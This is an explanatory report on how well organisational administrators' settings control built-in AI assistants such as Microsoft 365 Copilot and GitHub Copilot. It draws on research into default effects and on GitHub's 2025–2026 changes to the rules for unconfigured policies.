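# Whether administrator controls over workplace AI assistants hold against vendor defaults and nudging

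## How an administrator controls an AI assistant, and what it means for a control to hold

Much of the software that organisations use for email, documents and programming now comes with an AI assistant built in. Microsoft puts Copilot into Microsoft 365, its package of Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and related programs. Google puts Gemini into Google Workspace, the business edition of Gmail, Drive and Docs. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and reviewing code, has GitHub Copilot. These assistants answer questions, draft and summarise text and, where the settings permit, search an organisation's mail and files. Some also carry out whole tasks without a person approving each step.

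An administrator, the person or team that manages software settings for a whole organisation, decides who may use the AI assistants. Administrators work inside a tenant, the organisation's separate account in the vendor's cloud, with its own users and settings. All three vendors supply switches for limiting the assistant, but they also design those switches, choose their default settings, and can later change what each switch controls. It is therefore unclear how far an administrator's restrictions determine what employees get.

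### From the vendor to the user

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is the assistant for people whose employers have not bought the full, paid Copilot. Microsoft offers it at no additional cost to holders of many ordinary licences, from Business Basic to E5, and even to people who have only Teams. An organisation does not have to order it, and declining to buy the paid Copilot does not block it.

Copilot Chat arrives in the tenant with default settings, which apply when nobody chooses otherwise. One of them determines whether the chat is "pinned", meaning that its button appears in the apps' navigation bar. Until spring 2025, the default was to ask users whether they wanted the button. Microsoft's *MC1045945* (2025), a notice to administrators dated 1 April, announced that the default would change to automatic pinning from 1 May. People tend to leave defaults alone, so a change like this takes effect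 in most tenants whose administrators do nothing.

Someone with the "AI administrator" role can select "Do not pin" for everybody or write a separate policy for chosen groups. Microsoft advises most customers against separate policies because they are complex to manage. A change can take 48 hours to reach users. The policy determines whether employees see the assistant's button in Outlook or Teams, and those who see it can still unpin it themselves.

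The administrator controls only the policy, and has few ways to restrict the assistant without relying on the vendor's settings. Microsoft neither recommends nor supports blocking Copilot Chat on the organisation's own network, for instance by domain or IP address, and warns that doing so may break the applications that contain it.

### What a setting can govern

Selecting "Do not pin" hides the Copilot Chat button but does not remove access. Employees can still open Copilot Chat at its web address, and can add it again from the app store unless the administrator has also blocked this. To remove access, the administrator has to restrict the Copilot app itself and take separate steps for Teams and for Microsoft's browser, Edge.

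The Chat button can also remain visible after an administrator has blocked access, so its presence or absence is poor evidence of whether an employee can use Chat. Under a change that Microsoft's *MC1197289* (2025) announced for early 2026, blocked employees still see Chat in the navigation of the Copilot app and learn that it is unavailable only when they open it. *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat for Copilot Premium and Basic users* (Asböck, 2026) describes similar behaviour in Teams at organisations that have not moved to Microsoft's newer app management system.

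"Turning Copilot off" can refer to several settings besides visibility and access. The licence determines what a user is entitled to, and an administrator can remove parts of it. Asböck shows how to remove only the part of the paid Copilot licence that provides chat over company data. The user is left with a mostly web-based chat but keeps Copilot in Word and meeting recaps in Teams. Asböck calls this "a curious configuration" and expects help desk calls from people who cannot tell which product they have. Installation is separate from licensing, and even if an administrator does not deploy the Copilot app to anyone, employees can get it from the store themselves unless the administrator has limited it there to named groups.

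The settings that matter most for confidentiality control which company data the assistant may read, and Microsoft provides several. A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "confidential", attached to a file. If the label also encrypts the file, Copilot summarises it only for users with the rights to view it and extract its contents. Data loss prevention rules can bar Copilot from content that carries a given label. Microsoft is still developing these rules, and Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that the message users see when they are blocked can now include a link to the organisation's own compliance advice. Another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, keeps a whole document site out of Copilot's results without changing who may open its files.

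Another party is the model provider, the company whose language model writes the answers. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced on 5 November 2026 that European organisations would get models from the AI company Anthropic inside the zone where Microsoft has committed to keep European customers' data. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will enable these models by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled the setting. GitHub's *Learning about new features and models* lists a small set of "utility models" that run background features. Enterprises cannot disable these models, and GitHub advises enterprises to monitor them.

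Finally, logging determines what the organisation can find out afterwards. Microsoft's audit logs record users' prompts, the resources Copilot opened to answer them, and administrators' changes to AI settings.

### On, off, unconfigured, delegated

An administrator makes an explicit choice by selecting a state for a setting and saving it. A setting with no saved choice is unconfigured and follows the vendor's default. Employees cannot tell the two apart, because an unconfigured setting normally behaves the same as one explicitly set to "on" or "off". When the vendor changes the default, unconfigured settings change with it, but explicit choices should stay as they are.

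How a setting behaves until an administrator configures it follows no general rule, even within one vendor. Microsoft treats an unconfigured setting as permission for one Copilot feature and lets each employee decide on another. At GitHub, an unconfigured setting follows another policy, which GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* describes.

| Setting | Administrator selects "on" | Administrator selects "off" | Unconfigured |
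|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing inside the Microsoft Copilot app | Users can browse | Users cannot browse | Users can browse |
| Actions by Cowork, a Copilot feature that acts on the user's behalf | Cowork can act; users cannot change this | Cowork cannot act; users cannot change this | Each user decides |
| Web search in Copilot Chat, commercial tenant | Search available | No search | Search available, unless the administrator has disabled a wider group of optional online features |
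| Web search in Copilot Chat, US government community and defence tenants | Search available | No search | No search |
| A generally available model in GitHub Copilot | Users can select it | Users cannot select it | Follows a separate policy on default availability |

GitHub defines an unconfigured model, for an enterprise, as one that nobody has added to the list on the enterprise's model settings page. Every new model starts out unconfigured, so an administrator who has made a decision about every model in the list will have an unconfigured one again as soon as GitHub releases another.

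An administrator can delegate a choice to a lower level. A GitHub enterprise contains smaller units called organisations, which might be departments or subsidiaries, and for most policies the enterprise administrator can enable a feature, disable it or let the organisations decide. If two organisations in the same enterprise have both given an employee access but set a policy differently, GitHub usually applies the less restrictive setting, so the employee may be able to use a feature that one of them has disabled. If the access comes from two separate enterprises, GitHub almost always applies the most restrictive setting.

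### Release stages and notices

Vendors release features in stages. At GitHub, a private preview goes to a few invited customers, a public preview goes to any eligible customer who opts in, and a generally available feature goes to all customers with full support. The move from preview to general availability can change which administrators have to act. GitHub keeps preview models off by default, but a generally available model that hasn't been configured follows the default policy. If that policy is on, an administrator who doesn't want the model has to turn it off.

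Microsoft lets customers adjust when they receive new features. Under the scheme in Microsoft's *MC1282306* (2026), which began with Copilot, a tenant can get features early through a programme called Frontier, get them at general availability (the default), or choose "Deferred release", which delays eligible major features by 30 days. Deferral gives a security team a month to examine a feature before it arrives, but does not prevent its arrival.

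Administrators learn of all this from the vendor's notices. Microsoft posts its notices in the Message center, a feed inside the administrator's console. It promises at least 30 days' notice there of major updates that require action, including new services that are on by default and changes to where data is stored or accessed. Microsoft rarely adds an "Act by" date to a post and tells administrators to pay extra attention when it does. It cannot tell customers the exact day a change will reach their tenants.

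The person who needs the notice may not see it. The compliance administrator role has no access to the Message center, and notices about data privacy go only to global administrators and holders of a special reader role. Posts generally disappear 30 days after the period they describe. GitHub announces new models in a public changelog and recommends that administrators keep up with it. In both systems, the deadline applies whether or not anybody has read the post.

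### Four tests, and a hospital

Organisations want this control for confidentiality, record-keeping and supervision. An assistant that searches everything an employee has permission to open will find files the employee would never have come across. An organisation may also have to show later what staff asked and what the assistant answered, or delete such material on schedule. Supervision matters more as assistants do more. GitHub separates assistive features, where a user approves every change, from agentic ones, which research, plan and make changes by themselves. An employer may accept suggestions but want a say over unattended work. Public bodies have these concerns too, and Asböck notes that Copilot Chat's activation by default came up in the Swiss Parliament in 2026.

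A control is binding if users get the state the administrator chose, at every entry point and after every update. An entry point is any place from which a user can reach the assistant, such as an app, a sidebar, a web address or a key on the keyboard. Three tests follow from this definition. Coverage is whether the control works at every entry point, persistence is whether it survives updates and redesigns, and effect is whether it does what its label describes. A fourth test, verifiability, is whether the administrator can check the other three.

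A hypothetical hospital decides that no AI assistant may read patient correspondence, meaning letters, emails and scanned referrals to or about patients. After a merger, half its clinics use Google Workspace and half use Microsoft 365.

The first way a control can fail is by not covering every route to the data. Google turns Gemini on by default across Workspace and, in some editions, lets administrators turn it off for individual services. In the Google clinics, the letters are stored in Drive, so the administrator turns Gemini off there. But a secretary working in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a letter in Drive, because turning Gemini off for one app does not protect that app's data from Gemini in other apps. In the Microsoft clinics, a doctor may have the letter open as a PDF in Edge. One policy stops Copilot Chat from reading the page when the doctor has signed in with a work account.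 A different policy covers the consumer version of Copilot, which the doctor can reach with a personal account from the same work profile. If the hospital sets only one of these policies, the other version of Copilot can still read the letter.

To illustrate persistence, suppose the hospital selected "Do not pin" in early 2025, hoping that staff who never saw Copilot Chat would not paste letters into it. Microsoft stopped applying that setting to the Copilot app on 25 July 2025 for tenants in the European Economic Area (the EU countries with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, and on 28 January 2026 for the rest of the world. The hospital's choice is still saved, but Chat is now visible in the app. If the hospital had blocked the Copilot app instead, the button would still have come back, but the block would have held.

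A setting's name can mislead administrators about what it does. Turning off Microsoft's "Let users access Microsoft apps in your tenant" does not turn off Copilot, even though Copilot is a Microsoft app. The hospital's programmers would find a similar problem at GitHub, where the policy "Copilot can search the web" does not affect internet access for Copilot's cloud agent, the version that works on code unattended. The hospital's best tool for the letters is probably a data loss prevention rule that bars Copilot from anything labelled as patient correspondence. Even when it works as designed, that rule can miss a scanned referral that nobody labelled.

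Verifiability is a separate test, because a control could bind without anyone at the hospital knowing. To check, the administrator can write a fictitious patient letter, sign in as a test employee and ask for the letter from each entry point. Some settings take too long to reach users for this to be done the same afternoon. For real use, the audit logs show which items Copilot opened and what labels those items carried, so if the control holds, a search for the patient label should return nothing. The logs also show whether a colleague has since changed a setting. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default, so a hospital that checks once a year will have lost about half of them.

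## How far defaults decide outcomes, and whether administrators resist them

When Microsoft made automatic pinning the default for Copilot Chat in May 2025, the change affected the tenants whose administrators had not saved a choice, so its impact depended on how many administrators leave such settings alone. People are more likely to end up with an option if it applies when they do nothing, a tendency that psychologists and economists have studied for more than two decades as the "default effect". Most of the evidence is about employees, consumers and patients, so it may not apply equally to administrators.

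### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults, which can operate together. The first is that keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it takes time, attention and sometimes a form or a phone call. The second is implied endorsement, in which people read the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is that the default serves as a reference point. People treat it as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains.

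All three could apply to an administrator who finds Copilot Chat already pinned. Changing the policy means finding it, understanding it and perhaps asking a manager. The administrator may assume Microsoft knows what suits most customers. Staff who already have the button may complain if it disappears.

The causes matter because they call for different remedies. If administrators keep the default because changing it takes effort, making it easier to change would help. If they keep it because they take it as advice, that would do little, but distrust of the vendor would greatly weaken the default's influence. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which defaults had less effect on people who did not trust whoever had designed the choice. If the default works by setting a reference point, timing matters, because refusing a feature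 before it arrives is easier than taking it away from people who have it.

### Pensions and organ donation

The best-known field evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a retirement savings scheme run through the employer. Until April 1998, employees had to enrol themselves. After that, the company automatically enrolled new employees unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

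The company had abolished a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have skewed the result. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing two groups who both had to enrol themselves, only one of which had faced the full waiting period. About 49% of each group had joined, so the waiting period seems to have made little difference.

The default influenced how much people saved as well as whether they saved. Among participants who had joined under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with around 10% of participants in the other groups. Many of the automatically enrolled people at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculated that such people could account for only 53% of new employees, while 65% were at the 3% rate. The other 12% of new employees would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate, usually a higher one. Similarly,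 an administrator who is glad to have an AI assistant may keep its preset combination of web search, data access and other options, even if they would never have chosen that combination themselves.

Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gap in participation between pay groups. Participation had ranged from 13% in the lowest pay group to 68% in the highest, but under automatic enrolment it ranged from 80% to 95%. The default most affected the people who were least likely to act on their own. The organisations least likely to act may be small ones where somebody manages the software alongside another job, although Madrian and Shea's data cannot show that.

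The most famous example is organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in European countries where people had to register as donors and in those that presumed consent unless people objected. Between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people counted as consenting in the countries that required registration, compared with between 86% (Sweden) and almost 100% (Austria) in the countries that presumed consent.

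Countries differ in many ways besides their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. They asked participants to imagine moving to a new state and finding themselves registered, or not registered, as a donor. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 82% chose to be donors when that was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Participants could change the answer with a single mouse click, so endorsement and the reference point, rather than effort, must explain most of the 40-point gap.

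The effect on transplants was much smaller. After allowing for differences in religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. Families can object, doctors may hesitate, and some organs have no suitable recipient. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospitals and staff that carry out transplants.

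A default can thus determine almost everyone's formal status but have only a modest effect on what happens next. An AI assistant enabled in 90% of tenants might have few regular users. Enabling it can still be enough to put confidentiality at risk, because if the assistant can search patient letters, one curious employee can expose them.

### How large the effect is after correction

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from 35 articles that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

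The results behind that average varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults had more effect on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold environmental preferences more strongly, though they call this speculation.

To find out which of the three causes was responsible, two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Defaults worked better where the coders saw signs of endorsement, or signs that people would regard the default as the status quo. The effort ratings did not predict how well defaults worked. This is weak evidence that effort is unimportant, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default. Governments and companies do vary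 it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Studies of friction offer a better test because they deliberately change the amount of effort required.

A larger dispute concerns publication bias. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and a small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. If studies without significant results stay unpublished, the average published effect will be too high.

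*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 450 results on "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, such as defaults, reminders, simpler information and comparisons with neighbours. The average effect size was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the average for defaults was 0.62. Small studies showed suspiciously large effects. Mertens and colleagues calculated that moderate publication bias would lower the overall average to 0.31 and severe bias would lower it below 0.1. They thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial and kept the average unadjusted for bias as their main result.

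Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the same data by averaging many statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data well. The estimated overall effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data supported neither an effect nor its absence. When they used only the most precise result from each study, this estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They published no separate estimate for defaults.

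In a second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections, which produced overall average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but named defaults as one of the few exceptions, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues.

| Source | What the average covers | Effect before correction | Effect after correction for publication bias |
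|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 | No separate figure |
| Maier and colleagues | Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12, or 0.23 using the most precise results |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04, or 0.11 using the most precise results |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

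The correction that raises the first figure may be unreliable. It adds studies that seem to be missing, on the assumption that a complete set would scatter symmetrically around the average. When results vary this much, asymmetry can have other causes, and Jachimowicz and colleagues themselves advise caution.

The low figures depend on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models used in both letters assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero includes nearly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the models imply that researchers found the harmful ones and left them unpublished. They may have, but most nudges might instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, and the data can't show which explanation is right. Under the same models,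 the average among the positive effects alone is 0.26 or 0.44.

The research-methods blog Data Colada considers all such averages meaningless because they mix studies that have little in common. Maier and colleagues partly accept this. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they write that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, since some nudges may well work. They still estimate that, after correction, only about a fifth of the nudges in academic studies have an effect above 0.3.

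Trials outside universities also find smaller effects. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for governments, covering 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the units' nudges raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points in academic journals. Because the records were comprehensive, DellaVigna and Linos assumed that selective reporting had not distorted them. If some failures were missing, the true effects would be even smaller. The pattern extends beyond nudging. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of many kinds of intervention and found that the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction.

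The pension result still stands, because the jump from 37% to 86% was measured among the employees of one company, not calculated by averaging small studies. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *For Better or For Worse*, also found participation above 85% at three large firms with automatic enrolment. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a separate meta-analysis, reports an effect size of 0.58 for defaults, although with only 14 observations the plausible range runs from 0.17 to 1.00. This evidence suggests that defaults often have a substantial effect and are among the strongest nudges, but it does not justify applying the 27-point average to a new setting.

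Longer-term research on retirement savings found that automatic enrolment changed who joined a plan far more than how much people eventually saved. James Choi and colleagues noticed that employees tended to stay at a low default contribution. The journal version of Madrian and Shea's paper, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), warns that automatic enrolment might reduce total savings after a few years, because people who would have picked a higher rate stay at the low one. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by Choi, David Laibson and other colleagues, follows nine pension plans over a longer period. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew their savings when they left, and in the long run automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income.

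### The closest software case: search engines

The most informative experiment on software defaults concerns the default search engine in a web browser. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96% of participants used Google for most searches.

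One group had to choose a default search engine and then received help setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After the two days, nobody paid them to keep Bing or told them to switch back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

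Almost no Google user wanted Bing when asked, yet nearly half of those who had accepted it as their new default still used it two months later. In an exit survey, 42% of the people who had kept Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to, and 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to this behaviour and concluded that switching took negligible effort and that inattention was the obstacle. They estimated that 34% of users persistently paid no attention to the choice.

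Another group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then chose a search engine freely. Of those who had switched, 33% stayed with Bing, and two thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. A default can therefore change what people want by giving them experience of a product. If a vendor turns on an AI assistant and the administrator reviews it three months later, some employees will have grown used to it, and the administrator will be deciding whether to take it away from them.

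The experiment also shows why a strong default effect is weak evidence that the default is good. Allcott and colleagues simulated a market in which Bing was the default in every browser. Bing's market share rose by 39 percentage points, but consumers were worse off by an estimated $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google kept using Bing.

Two features limit the comparison with a tenant. The participants knew about the change because they had accepted money to make it, whereas an administrator may miss a vendor's notice. The study also covered only desktop computers. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that includes iPhones. In one of its fifteen conditions, a small program sets the default for the participant, which is closer to what a software vendor does.

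### Whether administrators are different

Administrators have several advantages over the people in these studies. Managing settings is part of their job, vendors send them notices, and they can test a feature or consult colleagues before deciding. They may also have to explain the result, which gives them a reason to check the settings, whereas a consumer who ends up with an unwanted search engine mostly affects only themselves.

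*Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises research finding that people are about as susceptible to nudges when they deliberate as when they decide automatically, and that telling them about the nudge does not change this. The effect depends more on whether they already wanted the option. An administrator with a firm policy against AI assistants should therefore resist a default better than one who has no opinion yet. Many administrators will not have formed an opinion in the first months after a new feature appears.

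Researchers have examined responses to software defaults more directly in doctors than in other professionals. A hospital's electronic record system often fills in part of an order before the doctor sees it. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*, studied a system that began to prescribe the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, and few doctors had much reason to object to a cheaper equivalent.

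A randomised study of opioid painkillers found a weaker effect. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing*, varied the default number of tablets on the prescription form in two emergency departments. For each extra tablet in the default, doctors prescribed about a fifth of a tablet more, compared with the one full tablet expected if they had always accepted the default. Professional judgement countered much of the default's influence but did not remove it, even on a decision doctors make every day about a drug they know to be dangerous.

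A doctor has to complete each prescription and so sees the default every time, but an administrator can go for years without opening a particular settings page. The nearest evidence on this comes from people who run servers and storage systems. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, examined the configurations of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of open-source software. In every system, more than four in five settings were ones that most users had never set themselves.

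That is not necessarily neglect, since many of those settings were obscure and the default may have been correct for almost everyone. Xu and colleagues saw this as a design problem, in which developers had created more settings than anybody needed. But the result shows that technical expertise doesn't lead people to review every option, and the administrator of a large Microsoft 365 tenant has hundreds of policies to consider besides those for Copilot.

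Microsoft has also run something close to an experiment on whether administrators keep defaults. In 2019 it began turning on "security defaults" for new tenants, a package of basic protections that includes asking users for a second proof of identity when they sign in. Administrators can switch it off. Alex Weinert, then a Microsoft executive responsible for identity security, reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) that most customers left it on, and that tenants with it had 80% fewer compromised accounts than tenants overall. Microsoft then extended the package to older tenants that had never set up such protections.

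The older tenants are more revealing because their administrators had not turned on these protections, even though they had been available for some time at no extra charge. Some may have objected to the inconvenience for users, but it is hard to believe that they all preferred weaker security. Still, most customers keep the package, and that could reflect either inertia or agreement. Microsoft was recommending a measure that security specialists widely support, so an administrator who leaves it on may have considered it and approved. Administrators might more often reject a default that gives an assistant access to company files, because it is more contentious.

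None of these studies counted how many administrators change an AI assistant's default, which is the number needed to answer the question. Vendors could presumably work it out, since their systems have to record whether each tenant has saved a choice. The evidence on doctors and system operators makes it unlikely that administrators are immune to defaults, but we can't tell from it whether 10% or 60% of them would leave an unwanted assistant on.

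The effect of defaults matters more for administrators than for consumers because one administrator's decision covers a whole workforce. If the administrator of a 20,000-person organisation overlooks a default, it affects 20,000 accounts instead of one.

### A simple model

The same preferences can produce very different outcomes depending on the default, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a vendor releases a feature to many organisations. Let *n* be the share that notice in time, *u* the share that do not want the feature, *w* the share that want it, and *c* the share that succeed when they try to change the setting.

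If the feature is on by default, an organisation avoids it only if it notices the feature (*n*), doesn't want it (*u*) and completes the opt-out (*c*), so the share of organisations where the feature runs is 1 − *n·u·c*. If the feature is off by default, it runs only where an organisation notices it (*n*), wants it (*w*) and manages to turn it on (*c*), so the share is *n·w·c*.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of organisations notice the setting, 60% do not want the feature, 40% want it, and 80% of those who try to change the setting succeed. With the default on, the feature runs in 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 76% of organisations. With the default off, it runs in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16%. A vendor that turns the feature on by default could truthfully report that three quarters of its customers have it enabled, even though 60% of all its customers don't want it.

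The gap between the two results is 1 − *n·c*(*u* + *w*). If every organisation either wants the feature or does not, *u* and *w* add up to 1 and the gap becomes 1 − *n·c*. The default's effect then does not depend on preferences, only on how many organisations notice and how many of those that try can change the setting. The table varies these two quantities and keeps preferences the same.

| Situation | *n* | *c* | Runs if default is on | Runs if default is off | Gap in percentage points |
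|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented values above | 0.5 | 0.8 | 76% | 16% | 60 |
| Better notices | 0.9 | 0.8 | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Harder settings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 88% | 8% | 80 |
| As inattentive as the search users, with a trivial switch | 0.66 | 1 | 60% | 26% | 34 |
| Everyone notices and succeeds | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Either default leaves some organisations with the wrong result. With the invented values, the "on" default gives the feature to 36% of organisations that do not want it, and the "off" default withholds it from 24% that do. Fewer organisations get the wrong result when the default matches the majority's preference. But wrongly turning the feature on may be the more serious error, because an organisation can enable an assistant later but cannot undo the disclosure if the assistant shows staff confidential files.

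The model can also be fitted to the pension data. Under automatic enrolment, 14% of new employees were not in the plan, and under the old system 37% had joined. If preferences were the same in both groups, these figures imply that about 51% of employees acted on their own preferences, while the rest followed the company's default. Of those who acted on their preferences, roughly 73% wanted to save.

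The calculation makes several assumptions that will not hold in real organisations. It assumes that noticing and objecting are unrelated, but an organisation that strongly opposes AI assistants will probably watch the notices more closely, which would weaken the "on" default. It also assumes that turning a feature off is as easy as turning it on. If opting out is harder, *c* is lower for the organisations that object, and the "on" default becomes stronger.

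The model treats preferences as fixed, so it includes effort and inattention but leaves out endorsement and the reference point. In the organ donation experiment, everybody saw the question and could change the answer with one click, so *n* and *c* were close to 1 and the model would predict almost no gap, but the actual gap was 40 points. If administrators take a vendor's default as advice, or find that employees have become attached to the assistant, *u* will shrink under an "on" default and the feature will run in more organisations than the formula predicts.

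The model counts organisations equally, regardless of size, and assumes that the feature doesn't run once an administrator switches it off. It also covers only one decision. With the invented values, *n·c* is 0.4, so 40% of the organisations that object succeed in refusing. If an update cancelled that refusal, they would have to notice and act again. If their chance of success were again 40%, independent of the first attempt, only 16% of the objectors would still be without the feature, and it would run in about 90% of all organisations. Organisations that refused once are probably more alert than average, so fewer refusals would be lost than this estimate implies.

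## What happens to a setting nobody has touched: GitHub Copilot, 2025 to 2026

The calculation above treats a feature's default as fixed. But during 2026, GitHub changed the default from off to on for settings that customers on its company plans, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, had left alone. It did this first for AI models and then for features.

### From "disabled" to "enabled" in under a year

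On 4 November 2025, GitHub announced that it had fixed a fault in how policies pass from an enterprise to the organisations inside it. Some organisations had been able to enable Copilot policies that their enterprise administrator had left unconfigured. After the fix, an unconfigured enterprise policy counted as "Disabled" for the organisations in that enterprise. GitHub said the same would apply to future releases, with policies staying restricted "unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". To avoid disrupting work, GitHub left in place the policies that organisations had already enabled because of the fault.

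An enterprise administrator who wanted to keep a feature from the organisations had little reason to record a choice, because GitHub had confirmed in writing that the feature would stay off if no choice was saved.

Even then, the rule did not apply everywhere. GitHub Models, a separate service for trying out AI models, had a "No policy" option that let each organisation decide. In July, GitHub (2025) had also changed that service's "Enabled" option, which went from allowing organisations to turn the service on to forcing it on everywhere. An enterprise that had selected "Enabled" to give its organisations a choice would have had to switch to "No policy" to preserve that choice.

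In late July 2026, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced a reversal of the November rule for models. Copilot can send a developer's request to language models from several companies, and until then administrators had to turn on each new model by hand. Now any generally available model that nobody had configured would follow a single default, which GitHub set to on. Enforcement began on 26 August and, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*, reached different enterprises at different times up to 1 September.

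Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes the next change, which applied to features. GitHub announced it on 24 September, and it took effect on 22 October. It covered the generally available features on one settings page and two policies kept elsewhere. One policy governs Copilot code review, in which the assistant comments on proposed changes to code. The other governs MCP servers, which connect Copilot to tools and data outside the code. In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, Convective, a consultancy that sets up such tools, thinks the MCP policy has the most reach and advises companies never to leave it to a default.

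| In force from | Setting | What happens if nobody has recorded a choice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GitHub Models | Each organisation decides |
| November 2025 | Copilot policies at enterprise level | Disabled for the organisations below |
| 26 August to 1 September 2026 | Generally available models | Follows the model default, which is on unless an administrator changes it |
| 22 October 2026 | Generally available features | Follows the feature default, which is on unless an administrator changes it |

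### How GitHub carried out the change

Each change began with a 28-day window in which administrators could set the new policy without affecting users. During the later window, GitHub showed a banner on the policy pages with the number of eligible features still unconfigured. Digital Matters recommends the banner as the quickest way to see how much would change, because GitHub had not published a full list of the affected features.

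The policy has three options for features. "Enabled" makes current and future features available unless an administrator objects. "Disabled" keeps current features off and holds future ones back until an administrator approves them. "Let organizations decide" leaves the decision to the owners of each organisation. If an owner does nothing, the organisation's unconfigured settings follow the default, as Convective points out, so choosing this third option does not in itself refuse any feature. One owner's inaction could also affect people in other organisations, because someone who has Copilot through two organisations usually gets the less restrictive setting, and so may get a feature that one of the owners has refused.

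When the model policy took effect, GitHub changed the label on models that no administrator had configured. It had planned to replace "unconfigured" with "inherits default", but settled on "Delegate to default policy". The new label is misleading because it implies that an administrator chose to delegate. If an administrator changes the default, the setting for every model with that label changes at once.

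Throughout, GitHub left models and features as administrators had explicitly set them, whether enabled or disabled. An administrator's choice about a preview also carries over when the feature becomes generally available.

Some things stay off whatever the default is:

- Previews remain opt-in, for models and features alike.
- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need an administrator's approval. They include DeepSeek and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot.
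- So do models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- If an enterprise has restricted Copilot to models that keep data in a chosen region, or to models that meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard, the default cannot enable any others.

The feature policy also leaves alone a setting that stores developers' local Copilot sessions in GitHub's cloud.

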